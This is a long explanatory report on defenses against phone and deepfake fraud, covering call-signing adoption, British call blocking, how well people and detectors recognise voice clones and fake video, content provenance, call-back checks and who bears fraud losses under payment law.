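| Criminal posing as the bank from a number they rent | A | The caller may use the number |

Even a false A is of some use, because investigators can trace the call to the company that signed it.

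DMARC's "reject" policy lets a bank ask email providers to refuse messages that fail authentication, but STIR/SHAKEN gives it no equivalent way to ask carriers to refuse unsigned calls in its name. The nearest equivalent is a list of numbers that organizations use only to receive calls. Ofcom has shared such a list with phone companies since 2019. If the number on a bank's cards is on the list, the victim's carrier can, without checking any signature, block a call that falsely shows that number.

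### How many calls arrive signed

The Internet Engineering Task Force published the core protocol in 2018, and the industry set up a body to govern the certificates that year. In March 2019, AT&T and Comcast announced what they believed was the first signed call between two companies' networks. Congress passed the TRACED Act that December, and the FCC then gave large phone companies until June 30, 2021, to sign calls on their internet-based networks.

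The FCC gave small companies more time. Those without lines of their own, which it suspected of carrying many illegal calls, had until June 2022, and most of the rest had until June 2023. Companies with older, non-internet lines had to upgrade them or help develop a way to sign calls on them. In April 2025 the FCC proposed requiring such a method, and in May 2026 it proposed repealing the remaining extensions.

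The best public series on adoption comes from TransNexus, which sells call-signing software and counts the signed calls its customers receive from other phone companies. The first two rows below use its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from January 2023* (2023), and the others use its reports for December 2023, October 2024, September 2025, December 2025, March 2026 and August 2026.

| Date | Calls arriving signed | Calls arriving signed at level A |
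|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | About 24% | About 20% |
| January 2023 | 27.2% | 16.9% |
| December 2023 | 33% | 24.0% |
| October 2024 | 49.3% | 31.4% |
| September 2025 | 38.0% | Not available |
| December 2025 | 44.4% | 30.1% |
| March 2026 | 42.7% | 27.8% |
| August 2026 | 54.8% | 33.8% |

The share first passed half in July 2026, when it reached 54.3%. TransNexus's sample has grown from over 100 phone companies in early 2023 to hundreds now, so some of the changes may reflect a different mix of companies.

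As with DMARC, a few large companies were years ahead of everyone else in signing calls. Transaction Network Services (TNS), which analyzes calls for carriers, reported in *Mind the STIR/SHAKEN Gap* (2023) that 80% of calls from the seven largest US carriers were already signed. TNS (2026) found that 85% of traffic between those carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones.

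### Lost signatures

A signature travels in the message that sets up an internet call. Older lines cannot carry it, so a single older link anywhere on the route removes it. If 80% of the links between companies could carry signatures, a call that crossed one link would arrive signed 80% of the time, but a call that crossed three would arrive signed only 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). For 90% of three-link calls to arrive signed, about 97% of links would have to carry signatures.

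This probably explains why the share of signed calls fell in 2025 although more companies had permission to sign. TransNexus suspects that some signers also deliberately send calls over older lines so that nobody can trace the calls back to them. That is a guess, but a company that profits from illegal calls would have a reason to do it. When the FCC asked in 2025 how well signing worked, eight of the responses cited older lines as a problem and five cited improper use of level A, according to TransNexus' *Comments on STIR/SHAKEN efficacy*.

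### Companies that vouch for fraudsters

The company that chooses the level has little reason to be strict, because the caller pays it and the person who might lose money is usually another company's customer. In TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from July 2026* (2026), the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls (automated calls that play a message) gave level A to 98.6% of the calls they signed. In August they gave it to 71%.

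Level A is still useful evidence. Robocalls made up 1.6% of calls signed at level A in August 2026, compared with 3.2% of all calls and 7.8% of those signed at level C. But a criminal can get a valid level A signature by renting a number. In December 2025 the FCC tightened its rules for internet phone companies that obtain numbers directly, saying that robocallers were using such companies to get around call signing (FCC, 2025).

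The FCC's May 2026 proposals would define the three levels in its own rules, restrict when a company may use them, and require companies to vet the carriers that send them calls. The FCC has not yet adopted the proposals.

Blocking every unsigned call would, for now, stop too many calls that aren't robocalls. In August 2026, 45.2% of calls arrived unsigned and 3.2% were robocalls. Even if every robocall had been unsigned, blocking unsigned calls would have stopped 13 other calls for each robocall. The real ratio would be higher because many robocalls are signed.

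Signing has not clearly reduced the number of robocalls either. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Nearly 4.4 Billion Robocalls in December* (2025) counts 52.8 billion in 2024 and puts the yearly total at about 50 to 55 billion for four years. The share of signed calls roughly doubled over that period. There were 44.5 billion robocalls in the first ten months of 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, although the monthly number had been falling since April (YouMail's count for October). YouMail sells a call-blocking app, and its totals include legal calls such as appointment reminders. Complaints to the FCC did fall, according to In Compliance Magazine's *FCC Releases Annual Robocall Report*, but people may complain less for other reasons.

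### A true number and a false voice

In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a robocall in an AI clone of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary. It displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had signed them at level A. It later paid $1 million to settle with the FCC, which also fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million.

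In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. That law generally bans calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the recipient has agreed to them, and recipients can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The ruling removed a possible loophole for telemarketers and political campaigns, but it does much less against foreign gangs that already ignore the law.

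Correct signing would have marked the New Hampshire calls as doubtful, because the number was forged. Signing doesn't help when the number is genuine. A criminal can clone a grandson's voice, call from a prepaid mobile and say the phone is borrowed, and the carrier may properly give the call an A. The call may also get an A if the criminal has taken over the grandson's own number. WhatsApp calls and video meetings, like the one that deceived Arup's employee, don't use the phone network's signatures.

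### Britain's alternative

Ofcom consulted on call signing in 2023. Consumer groups generally supported it, while phone companies doubted that it would work. Ofcom's *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024) decided against it for the time being, for these reasons:

- Foreign phone companies don't have to follow British rules, so a signature on a call from abroad would often identify only the company that brought it into Britain.
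- Signing would not show whether a call from abroad with a British mobile number came from a real customer who was traveling.
- It would be complex, costly and slow to introduce, and other measures might reduce forgery sooner.

*Yet More Disinformation Spread about STIR/SHAKEN and the UK*, published on Commsrisk, a trade news site that opposes call signing, attributes the decision to a rebellion by the phone companies.

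Britain has relied instead on the fact that calls from abroad should rarely display a British landline number. In 2021, the industry published guidance on blocking calls that do. Ofcom's rules covered the Network Number from May 2023 and the Presentation Number, which is the one people see, from January 2025.

A phone company can block these calls largely on its own. When BT began doing so, it stopped up to a million a day in the first month and received very few complaints about mistakes. Large phone companies now block about 1% of all calls entering their networks. In February 2025, 42% of phone users had received a suspicious call in the previous three months (Ofcom, 2025). A year later, the share was 37%.

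Losses from authorized payment fraud that began with a call or text also fell, from about £213 million in 2022 to £160 million in 2025, according to figures from the banking trade body UK Finance that Ofcom quotes. Their share of all authorized payment fraud losses fell from 44% to 28%, while the total rose. Blocking may explain only part of the drop, because the figures include texts and banks were improving their own checks.

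### Forged mobile numbers

The rules exempted mobile numbers because British customers traveling abroad need to call home. A call on a foreign 4G or 5G network goes through the customer's home network, which checks the number, but a call on an older network may enter Britain through a company that has no way to check it.

Scammers seem to have responded to the landline rule by forging British mobile numbers. Phone companies reported more calls from abroad with British mobile numbers after the rule took effect. In early 2026, Ofcom asked mobile operators how many such calls they received, and the total was about six times the number that the operators knew to be genuine. Some of the rest came from legitimate internet-based services, so the share that was forged is uncertain.

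From July 15, 2027, Ofcom expects companies to hide the number on any such call that they can't verify. The call will still go through. In Ofcom's survey, 24% of people said they were likely to answer a call from an unfamiliar British mobile number, and 17% a call from a withheld number. Hiding the number may therefore reduce answered calls by less than a third.

Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia go further. When a call arrives from abroad with a domestic mobile number, the receiving company asks the operator that owns the number whether the customer is roaming. This defense is two-sided because every operator has to answer such queries. Ofcom says that Britain has no equivalent system to build on, and that some of the countries with more complete checks have fewer operators or license the companies that bring in foreign calls.

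In 2023, Ireland's regulator also declined to adopt signing because it works only on internet-based networks. France required signing by June 2023 but did not enforce the deadline at first.

### Screening and warnings on the phone itself

A phone can protect its owner without help from the network. Google's Pixel phones have offered Call Screen since 2018. An automated voice asks callers who they are and what they want, and the owner reads the answers before deciding whether to pick up. Apple added a similar feature to iPhones in September 2025. Screening deters callers who play a recording or hang up when questioned, but a patient scammer or a conversational AI can give a plausible answer.

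In November 2024 Google began testing scam warnings during calls on Pixel phones in the United States, and it has since extended them to several other countries. Software on the phone checks the conversation for patterns such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer, then alerts the owner with a sound, a vibration and a message. Detection depends on what the caller asks for, so it can work even when the number is genuine and the voice is a perfect clone. But the feature runs only on some models, and owners have to turn it on.

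There is little evidence on how well these features work. Google said in October 2025 that Android protected people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That figure is Google's own, counts attempts, and doesn't separate calls from texts. There seems to be no public controlled trial showing whether warnings during calls reduce losses.

### Counting the years

There is no reliable count of forged calls from the early years, so the table starts the phone columns in 2009, when Congress was drafting its ban. Numbers in parentheses are years since large-scale harm began.

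| Milestone | Email sender authentication | US call signing | British blocking of foreign calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale harm | 1995 | 2009 | 2009 |
| First working defense | 2007, PayPal and Yahoo (12) | 2019, AT&T and Comcast (10) | 2019, list of receive-only numbers (10) |
| Common standard | 2006, SPF (11) | 2018 (9) | 2021 (12) |
| Half coverage | About 2020, SPF on popular domains (25) | July 2026 (17) | No published figure |
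| Enforced coverage | Not yet | Not yet | January 2025 for landline numbers (16), July 2027 planned for mobile numbers (18) |

A different starting year would change the phone totals but not the time between a standard and its general use. Call signing took eight years to go from its standard to half of calls, while SPF took about 14 to reach half of popular domains. The comparison is rough because one figure counts calls and the other counts domains, and because US phone companies had a legal deadline that most domain owners did not. Even with that deadline, they moved more slowly than the US federal agencies ordered to adopt DMARC, because many phone companies had to replace equipment and their signatures still depended on every other company along the route. Britain took only about four years to go from industry guidance to a full rule on landline numbers, partly because each company could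 block the calls at the edge of its own network.

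## Can people or software recognize a cloned voice or face?

Neither people nor software can reliably tell a cloned voice or a fake video from a real one. In one large test, listeners mistook a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. Detection programs that scored above 90% in the laboratory did little better than guessing on newer fakes. Digitally signed photos and videos may help eventually, but few devices produce them and the signatures are easy to lose. The best defenses available now, such as calling back on a known number, work no matter how good the fake is, but nobody knows how many people use them.

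### What a convincing fake costs

A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices from two short recordings of each, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. The man who made the recording for the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire used the same service and received $150.

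Voice-cloning services often do little to check that the speaker has agreed. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a Consumer Reports test of six voice-cloning products. Four let the testers easily clone a voice from publicly available audio, and only asked users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to do so.

Faking live video is nearly as cheap. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (Firc, Drtil and colleagues, 2026), a single public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough to replace a caller's face with someone else's during a video call.

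### What listeners hear

Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They did not mention that some voices might be AI-generated. Tang and Groh (2026), in *VIPBench*, asked 1,290 listeners the same question about recordings and clones of 100 public figures. These are the shares of pairs that listeners judged to be one person:

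| Pair of clips | Barrington and colleagues (median listener) | Tang and Groh (all judgments) |
|---|---|---|
| Two real recordings of one person | 100% | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 83% | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 11% | 26% |

Listeners accepted both clones and real recordings less often in the newer study. Tang and Groh took their real recordings from interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies from one occasion to another. In both studies, listeners accepted a clone 10 to 17 percentage points less often than a second real recording, so clones are not perfect copies, but most people still accept them.

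Barrington and colleagues asked another 300 people whether single clips were real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices. Someone who hung up whenever a voice sounded artificial would therefore hang up on about a third of genuine callers and still believe about four in ten clones.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* notes that its listeners didn't know the speakers, and that a clone may be less convincing to a partner or close friend. That is plausible, but a parent who hears a child crying on a bad phone line is in a worse position than a volunteer comparing two clean clips. Brief practice doesn't seem to help. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make them better at identifying those voices.

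Banks that use a customer's voice as a password have a similar problem, because a program that is good at recognizing a voice is also good at recognizing a clone of it. Tang and Groh tested programs that judge whether two recordings come from the same speaker. When they set the four best programs to accept only 3% to 5% of clones of other people's voices, the programs accepted 95% to 97% of clones of the right person's voice.

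### What viewers see

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of video. It used clips of one person speaking to a camera, an audience or an interviewer, with the fakes made by seven video generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. An estimated 118 students watched five-second clips without sound and correctly identified 76% of the real videos and 53% of the fake ones.

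The students did somewhat better than guessing, although Shykula and colleagues call the second figure near chance. They labeled 53% of the fake videos and 24% of the real ones as fake, whereas someone guessing would apply that label equally often to both. They caught 77% of the clips from one commercial generator, but only 25% of those that an open-source generator had made from the first frame of a real video. That is almost the same as the 24% of real videos they wrongly called fake, so they could not tell those clips from real footage.

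Other studies found similar or slightly better results with different fakes. In *Is this real?* (Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 1,901 students correctly classified 50% of older face-swap videos and 75% of real ones. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) correctly classified 72% of the fakes and 79% of the real videos, but they were equally confident about both, so their confidence was little help in spotting mistakes.

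These tests may overstate how well people would spot a fake in a real fraud, since every participant knew that some of the videos were fake. But the students in the newest test saw only five seconds of silent video, while a victim on a video call has minutes and can ask questions.

### How detectors work, and why they fail

A detector learns from recordings that people have labeled real or fake, much as a spam filter learns from sorted mail. It scores each new recording for traces that the generating software leaves, such as a seam around a swapped face, flicker between frames or unusual patterns in the sound.

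These traces belong to particular generators, and a new one may leave different traces. In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this by running each detector on the benchmarks its developers had used and on videos, audio and images that users of social media and a deepfake-checking site had flagged as suspicious in 2024. Shykula and colleagues compared detectors on an established benchmark and on their own clips. The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random real recording, so guessing would score 50%.

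| Detector | Harder test | Score on established benchmark | Score on harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Circulating video, 2024 | 96% | 63% |
| FTCN | Circulating video, 2024 | 87% | 50% |
| AASIST | Circulating audio, 2024 | 100% | 43% |
| P3 | Circulating audio, 2024 | 100% | 58% |
| DFD-FCG | Clips from 2025–26 generators | 94% | 50% |
| PwTF-DVD | Clips from 2025–26 generators | 92% | 63% |
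| GenD-PE | Clips from 2025–26 generators | 90% | 70% |

Commercial products did better, and the best correctly classified 78% of the circulating videos and 89% of the audio in December 2024. Chandra and colleagues estimate that trained human analysts, who can also trace a recording to its source, would get at least 90% right. The audio figure is probably too high, because the team sometimes relied on commercial detectors when deciding which recordings were fake. But the collection may be unusually hard to classify, since people tend to submit recordings they can't judge themselves.

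Retraining recovers much of the loss. When Chandra and colleagues trained the detectors on 60% of their collection and tested them on the rest, P3's score on audio rose from 58% to 92% and GenConViT's score on video rose from 63% to 82%. Shykula and colleagues trained GenD-PE on clips from one newer open-source generator. The detector's score on Google's Veo 3.1 rose from 77% to 96%, but its score on another commercial generator, Kling 3.0, stayed at about 70%. Training the detector on clips from a different open-source generator lowered its average score.

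Customers' reports kept spam filters up to date, but a fraudulent call usually leaves no recording, and a victim who never suspects a cloned voice won't report one. Developers of voice detectors probably get far fewer new examples than mail providers do as a result.

### Compressed calls

Phone and internet calls compress speech, which discards some of the detail that detectors rely on. Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, tested a simple detector that measures 36 features of a voice. They report its error rate at the setting where the share of fakes it misses equals the share of real voices it wrongly flags. Compression raised that rate from 9.5% to 23.5%. When the detector used only the four most robust features, the rate rose less, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but ended up almost as high.

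Newer compression methods can also make real voices look fake to detectors. They use a neural network to rebuild the speech at the receiving end, as many voice generators do in their last step. *Exposing and Mitigating Neural Codec Vulnerabilities in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that this kind of compression sharply weakened detectors. Detectors trained on speech that had gone through such a network were the most fragile and flagged more genuine compressed speech as fake. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) also found more errors at lower data rates. With two of the methods, most errors were real voices labeled as fake.

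### When one call in 10,000 is fake

Even a much better detector would struggle on ordinary phone calls, because so few of them are fake. Suppose a detector catches 95% of cloned voices and wrongly flags only 2% of real ones, and one call in 10,000 uses a clone. Out of a million calls:

- 100 are fake, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are real, and it flags 2% of them, or 19,998.
- It raises 20,093 alarms, of which 95 are correct.

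Only about one alarm in 210 is correct, and people who get that many false warnings will soon ignore them. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one genuine call in 10,500.

The same detector does much better where fakes are common:

| Where the detector is used | Share that is fake or spam | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| All phone calls | 0.01% | 0.5% |
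| Calls asking a company to change bank details (invented share) | 2% | 49% |
| Email, with spam at its 2025 share | 45% | 97% |

This is one reason spam filters were easier to make useful. A voice detector makes more sense at a company's payment desk, where a false alarm means one extra phone call, than on everyone's phone.

### Signing what is real

Content provenance works the other way around. Instead of looking for signs of a fake, a device or program attaches a signed record to a genuine recording or image, saying where it came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from an industry group called C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A photo gets its record in four steps:

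1. The camera app calculates a fingerprint of the image, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture.
2. The app signs the fingerprint, along with a statement of how it made the image, using a private key. A certificate ties that key to the app or device.
3. If someone edits the photo in a program that supports the standard, the program adds a record of the changes and signs again.
4. The viewer's software checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the picture.

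The signature authenticates the camera or program, much as a phone company's signature authenticates a number. It does not establish who is in the picture or whether the scene was staged.

Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS has argued for such cameras for more than a decade. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls raising the idea with major technology companies, including Apple in about 2016, and being too early. Support on phones is now growing:

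| Product | Support in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google Pixel 10 | Adds a C2PA record to every photo from its camera app |
| Google Photos | Shows C2PA records and adds edits to them |
| YouTube | Can label a video as "captured with a camera" |
| Apple iPhone 18 Pro | Signs photos with Apple's own system |

Lynch and Hanna (2025) announced the Pixel feature in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*. Samsung also follows the C2PA standard, according to Android Authority. Apple's feature, Reference Image, is optional and works only with the iPhone 18 Pro's main camera, according to *Apple says iPhone 18 Pro's camera beats Android security* (The News International, 2026). Google and Apple, the two largest makers of phone software, have therefore chosen different systems, as AOL and Microsoft did for email in 2004, and websites may have to support both.

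The records also get lost easily. Android Authority's reviewer found the Pixel's data easy to remove, and every app and website has to add its own support for the standard. *C2PA Adoption in 2026 Hardware Platforms and Verification Reality*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, says platforms still strip the records when users upload files. A screenshot doesn't carry the original record either.

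An unsigned photo or video therefore can't be judged genuine or fake by its missing signature. It may be fake, or it may come from an older phone or have passed through a site that removed the signed record. A bank that refused every unsigned video would refuse nearly all the genuine ones. The same critical-mass problem delayed email authentication. A criminal can send unsigned material and rely on the victim not to expect a signature.

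A signed image may not be genuine either. Developers quoted in InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that a camera will sign a photo of a screen that shows a fake. Buchanan's *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (2026) shows an AI-generated image with valid credentials and a fake video that YouTube labeled as captured with a camera.

For fraud, a larger limitation is that most of these records are attached to files. C2PA extended the standard to live streaming in December 2025, but a frightened parent on an ordinary phone call has no file to check.

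### Checks that don't depend on the fake

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) argues that a familiar voice or face should no longer count as proof of identity without a separate check. For both families and companies, the simplest check is to hang up and call the person on a known number.

Deborah Del Mastro, a mother in California, answered a call in May from a man who said that a drug cartel had kidnapped her 37-year-old daughter. She then heard what sounded like her daughter crying and apologizing. Arshad reports that she followed the man's instructions for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico. When she called her daughter, she learned that her daughter had been at work all day. The man had ordered her not to speak, and such callers have good reason to keep a victim on the line. The advice to call back is hard to follow in a panic.

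Families can also agree on a code word in advance, as Kimberly Hyun, a marketing professor who studies voices, recommends in the same article. They can use it during the call, which helps if the relative's own phone is unreachable. But everyone has to remember it under stress, and the person who receives the call has to ask for it without giving it away. A code word only works if people on both ends of the call have adopted it, though within a family that is only a few people.

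A live challenge in a video meeting, such as asking the other person to turn their head, exposes a recording like the one that deceived Arup's employee. A live face swap can respond because it copies the movements of the person behind it, so the challenge is then meant to cause visible errors in the swapped face.

Firc and colleagues tested this with six volunteers in 108 sessions, 36 genuine and 72 with a swapped face. On the same kind of score as in the detector table, an existing detector got 88% while the person sat still and 99% when the person performed five to nine randomly chosen actions. The complete system let through two of the 72 fakes but rejected four of the 36 genuine sessions. An 11% rejection rate is high for a bank with thousands of real customers, although with so few sessions the true rate could be much lower or higher.

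Asking people to cover part of their face made fakes from one of the two face-swap tools harder to detect than when people sat still. The tool had a setting that keeps hands visible in front of the false face, which may explain the result, but Firc and colleagues did not test it with the setting off. Challenges may therefore need regular updates, like spam filters. The fakes also took about a second longer to complete each action, which is another, weaker clue.

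A company can check accounts instead of faces. It can require employees to join meetings through their company accounts, preferably with a passkey, and label everyone else as a guest. This stops an outsider with a cloned face, but not a criminal who has hijacked a real account. It also doesn't help when the criminal hosts the meeting and sends an employee the link, unless the company forbids staff to act on payment instructions given in meetings hosted by outsiders.

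### Do people use these checks?

There seem to be no reliable figures on how many families have a code word or how often companies call back before paying. The known cases can't show how often these checks work, because successful frauds end up in police reports while a call-back that stops one may leave no record. Losses from business email compromise kept rising for years after the FBI began recommending call-backs, which suggests that many companies weren't making them, although losses might have risen further without the advice.

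Companies can depend less on memory by using payment software that blocks transfers to a new account until a second employee has recorded a call to a known number. Families have no equivalent and must rely on someone remembering to hang up.

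## Who bears the losses, and does that decide who builds the defenses?

In the email era, mail providers and their users bore most of the cost of spam, and American banks refunded most of the money that thieves took with stolen passwords. People whom criminals tricked into sending money themselves usually bore the loss, and much AI-enabled fraud uses the same kind of trick. Making a party pay for losses speeds up a defense if that party can build it, as the switch to chip cards shows. Britain has required refunds for most people tricked into sending money since October 2024, but total losses seem to have risen in the first full year.

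### Who paid for spam

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. Spam therefore cost other people about $100 for each dollar it earned. The ratio would be higher if the costs, like the income, covered the whole world. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) gives an income of around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about $67 per dollar.

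The Storm botnet's pharmacy spam is one example of how such a ratio arises. It brought in $2,731 from 350 million messages. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, assumed that 1% of them reached an inbox and that each took two seconds of someone's time. Recipients would then have lost 1,944 hours, worth about $28,000 at twice the US minimum wage ($14.50 an hour), or ten times the sales.

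No law made mail providers liable for spam, but they paid for servers and filters because customers could leave for a rival with a cleaner inbox. Rao and Reiley note that spam would have cost far more without this private spending. Digitopoly replied that some of the cost comes with having an open system in which anyone can write to anyone. That is a fair objection to treating all $20 billion as waste that better policy could remove.

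### Why users ignored security advice

Defending against phishing took users' time, and Herley argued that they were right to refuse to spend more of it. In 2009 he put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. Someone on the minimum wage earns that in 2.6 minutes, so security advice that took longer than that to follow each year would cost users more than phishing did. If every user spent one minute a day checking web addresses, the time would be worth $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses.

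Even that comparison made the advice look better than it was, because banks absorbed most of the losses. The banks also had larger costs than the thefts. Herley calculated that if a tenth of Wells Fargo's 48 million customers needed help resetting a password, and each reset cost $10, the bank would spend $48 million.

The $60 million was a low estimate. The research firm Gartner had put phishing losses at $3.2 billion in 2007, but a minute a day of users' time would still have been worth five times as much. Losses are now much larger. *A Pervasive Threat* (Bera, 2025), a report for the Aspen Institute, estimates from a national survey that American adults lost at least $42.7 billion to fraud and scams in a year and did not recover it. That is about $160 per adult, compared with $88 for a minute a day at Herley's wage. Daily vigilance would be worth the time only if it prevented more than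 half of all losses.

Herley's argument applies to daily chores but not to rare checks. If every adult made two ten-minute phone calls a year to confirm unusual payments, the time would be worth about $5 each, and the calls would pay for themselves by preventing 3% of losses.

### What small mail operators paid

Some of the losses from fighting spam fell on honest people who ran their own mail servers. Carlos Fenollosa had run his since 1999. He set up SPF, DKIM and DMARC, and for ten years he sent only his own mail, and no spam, from the same internet address. Large providers still blocked or silently deleted his messages. *After self-hosting my email for twenty-three years* (Fenollosa, 2022) explains why he gave up and moved to one of those providers. He blames blocklists that cover whole ranges of addresses, so that one spammer can get other senders in the range blocked too. He proposes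 short bans that lengthen with each offense, and a way for legitimate operators to appeal.

This is one frustrated operator's account, and the providers would probably answer that they can't investigate every small server. But Berezin observes that anyone who sets up a new mail server in 2026 struggles to get its mail accepted. UC San Diego's *Who's Got Your Mail?* reports that more than a quarter of the domains that gave up hosting their own mail moved to Google or Microsoft. Convenience explains some of these moves, but a provider that blocks too much mail from small servers loses little, and may even gain customers, because the mistake harms the small operator instead.

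### Stolen money and sent money

Under payment law, who bears a fraud loss depends on who ordered the payment. In an unauthorized payment, the criminal orders it, for example with a stolen password. In authorized payment fraud, the deceived customer makes the payment personally. Suppose a criminal uses a cloned voice to phone a bank's customer and pose as its fraud department. If she reads out a login code and the criminal uses it to send $5,000, American law treats the payment as unauthorized and the bank must usually refund it. If the criminal instead persuades her to send the $5,000 herself, she will usually lose it.

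The Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rule, Regulation E, govern most electronic payments from consumers' accounts. A customer who reports an unauthorized payment within two business days can lose at most $50. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* confirms that a payment is unauthorized even if the criminal tricked the customer into revealing the code used to make it. Carelessness doesn't raise the customer's share of the loss, even if she wrote her PIN on the card. A bank's contract can't take these rights away.

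| What happens in the United States | Who usually bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A criminal tricks a consumer out of a login code and sends money through a payment app | The bank |
| A criminal persuades a consumer to send money through a payment app | The consumer, though the payment network Zelle has refunded some impostor scams since 2023 |
| A criminal breaks into a consumer's account and sends a wire transfer | In dispute |
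| A criminal breaks into a company's account and sends a wire transfer | The company, if the bank's security was reasonable and the bank followed it |
| A false invoice persuades a company's employee to pay | The company |

The last two rows fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies* (2025) summarizes Article 4A's test for unauthorized wires, which is whether the bank had commercially reasonable security procedures and followed them in good faith. The test rarely applies to business email compromise, because the victim's own employee sent the payment and the bank did what its customer asked.

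The bank that receives the money is hard to sue as well. In 2018 the manufacturer Studco sent about $559,000 to an account number that a criminal had emailed it, and the account was in an unrelated person's name. A trial court ordered the receiving credit union to pay, but an appeals court reversed in 2025 because Article 4A lets a bank rely on the account number unless it actually knows that the name doesn't match. American law therefore gives receiving banks a reason not to check whether names match.

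### The fight in American courts

The third row is the subject of a case that New York's attorney general brought against Citibank in 2024. She argues that a consumer's online wire transfer has three parts, and that Regulation E covers the part in which the bank takes money from the consumer's account, even if it doesn't cover the transfer between banks. Two other federal appeals courts have ruled that the law excludes wires, but neither had considered this theory, according to Adams and Reese's *Does Regulation E Apply to Consumer Online Wire Transfers?* The trial judge let the claim go ahead. A coalition led by the American Bankers Association asked the appeals court to reverse that decision, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA files amicus brief urging Second Circuit to reject EFTA expansion* (2025). The appeals court had not yet ruled in May 2026, according to Cozen O'Connor's *Second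 Circuit Decision Pending on Whether Reg E Applies* (2026).

The outcome matters because of contracts like Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers*, which makes customers responsible for all transfer requests in their name, "whether or not authorized", as far as the law permits and as long as the bank acted in good faith. Regulation E prohibits this for the transfers it covers. In November 2026 the bank added terms on customers' responsibility for AI agents that act on their behalf.

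Victims who sent the money themselves have had mixed results in court. In June 2026 a federal judge dismissed a Texan's claim that Citibank ignored warning signs while romance scammers took nearly $4 million from his family trusts, according to Law360's *Citibank Defeats Texas Man's $20M NFT Romance Scam Suit*. A state judge has let a similar case proceed against PNC Bank, whose 76-year-old customer lost $390,000 in a scam that began with a fake antivirus bill, as Place (2026) describes in *Should a bank ever be liable when a customer gets scammed?* PNC says it had no duty to step in. In July a New York judge also refused to dismiss the state's suit accusing Zelle's operator of enabling more than $1 billion in scams, as Pape (2026) reports in *Early Warning loses bid to toss NY Zelle fraud suit*. The state sued after the federal consumer regulator dropped its own case. The PNC and Zelle rulings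 only allow those cases to continue, so they don't yet make any bank liable.

### Does liability produce better defenses?

The best early evidence that those who bear the losses build the defenses comes from cash machines. In a 2001 paper, the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson compared countries with different rules on disputed withdrawals. American banks had to prove that the customer was wrong, while customers in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands had to prove that the bank was wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and later suffered waves of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security. The countries differed in other ways too, but the result is consistent with banks taking more care when their own money is at risk.

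Credit cards followed the same pattern. US law has limited a cardholder's loss to $50 since the 1970s, so card issuers bore much of the loss from fraud. From 1992 many of them bought a program called Falcon, which compares each purchase with the cardholder's habits. An issuer could use it on its own, as a mail provider can use a spam filter.

Chip cards could prevent counterfeiting only if both card issuers and shops adopted them. The card networks published a common standard in the mid-1990s, but twenty years later most American shops still read the magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy. Shops had little reason to buy chip readers because issuers paid for counterfeit fraud, and issuers gained little from adding chips that few shops could read. On October 1, 2015, the networks began charging counterfeit fraud to whichever side had not adopted the chip. The number of American shops accepting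 Visa chip cards rose from 392,000 that September to more than 3 million by the end of 2018. Visa reported that by March 2019 counterfeit fraud had fallen 87% at shops that had adopted chip readers.

That figure leaves out fraud that moved to shops without readers, and criminals also turned to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help. But the speed of the change is good evidence that liability can overcome a critical-mass problem. Each side could fix its own half of the problem, and paid for the fraud if it didn't.

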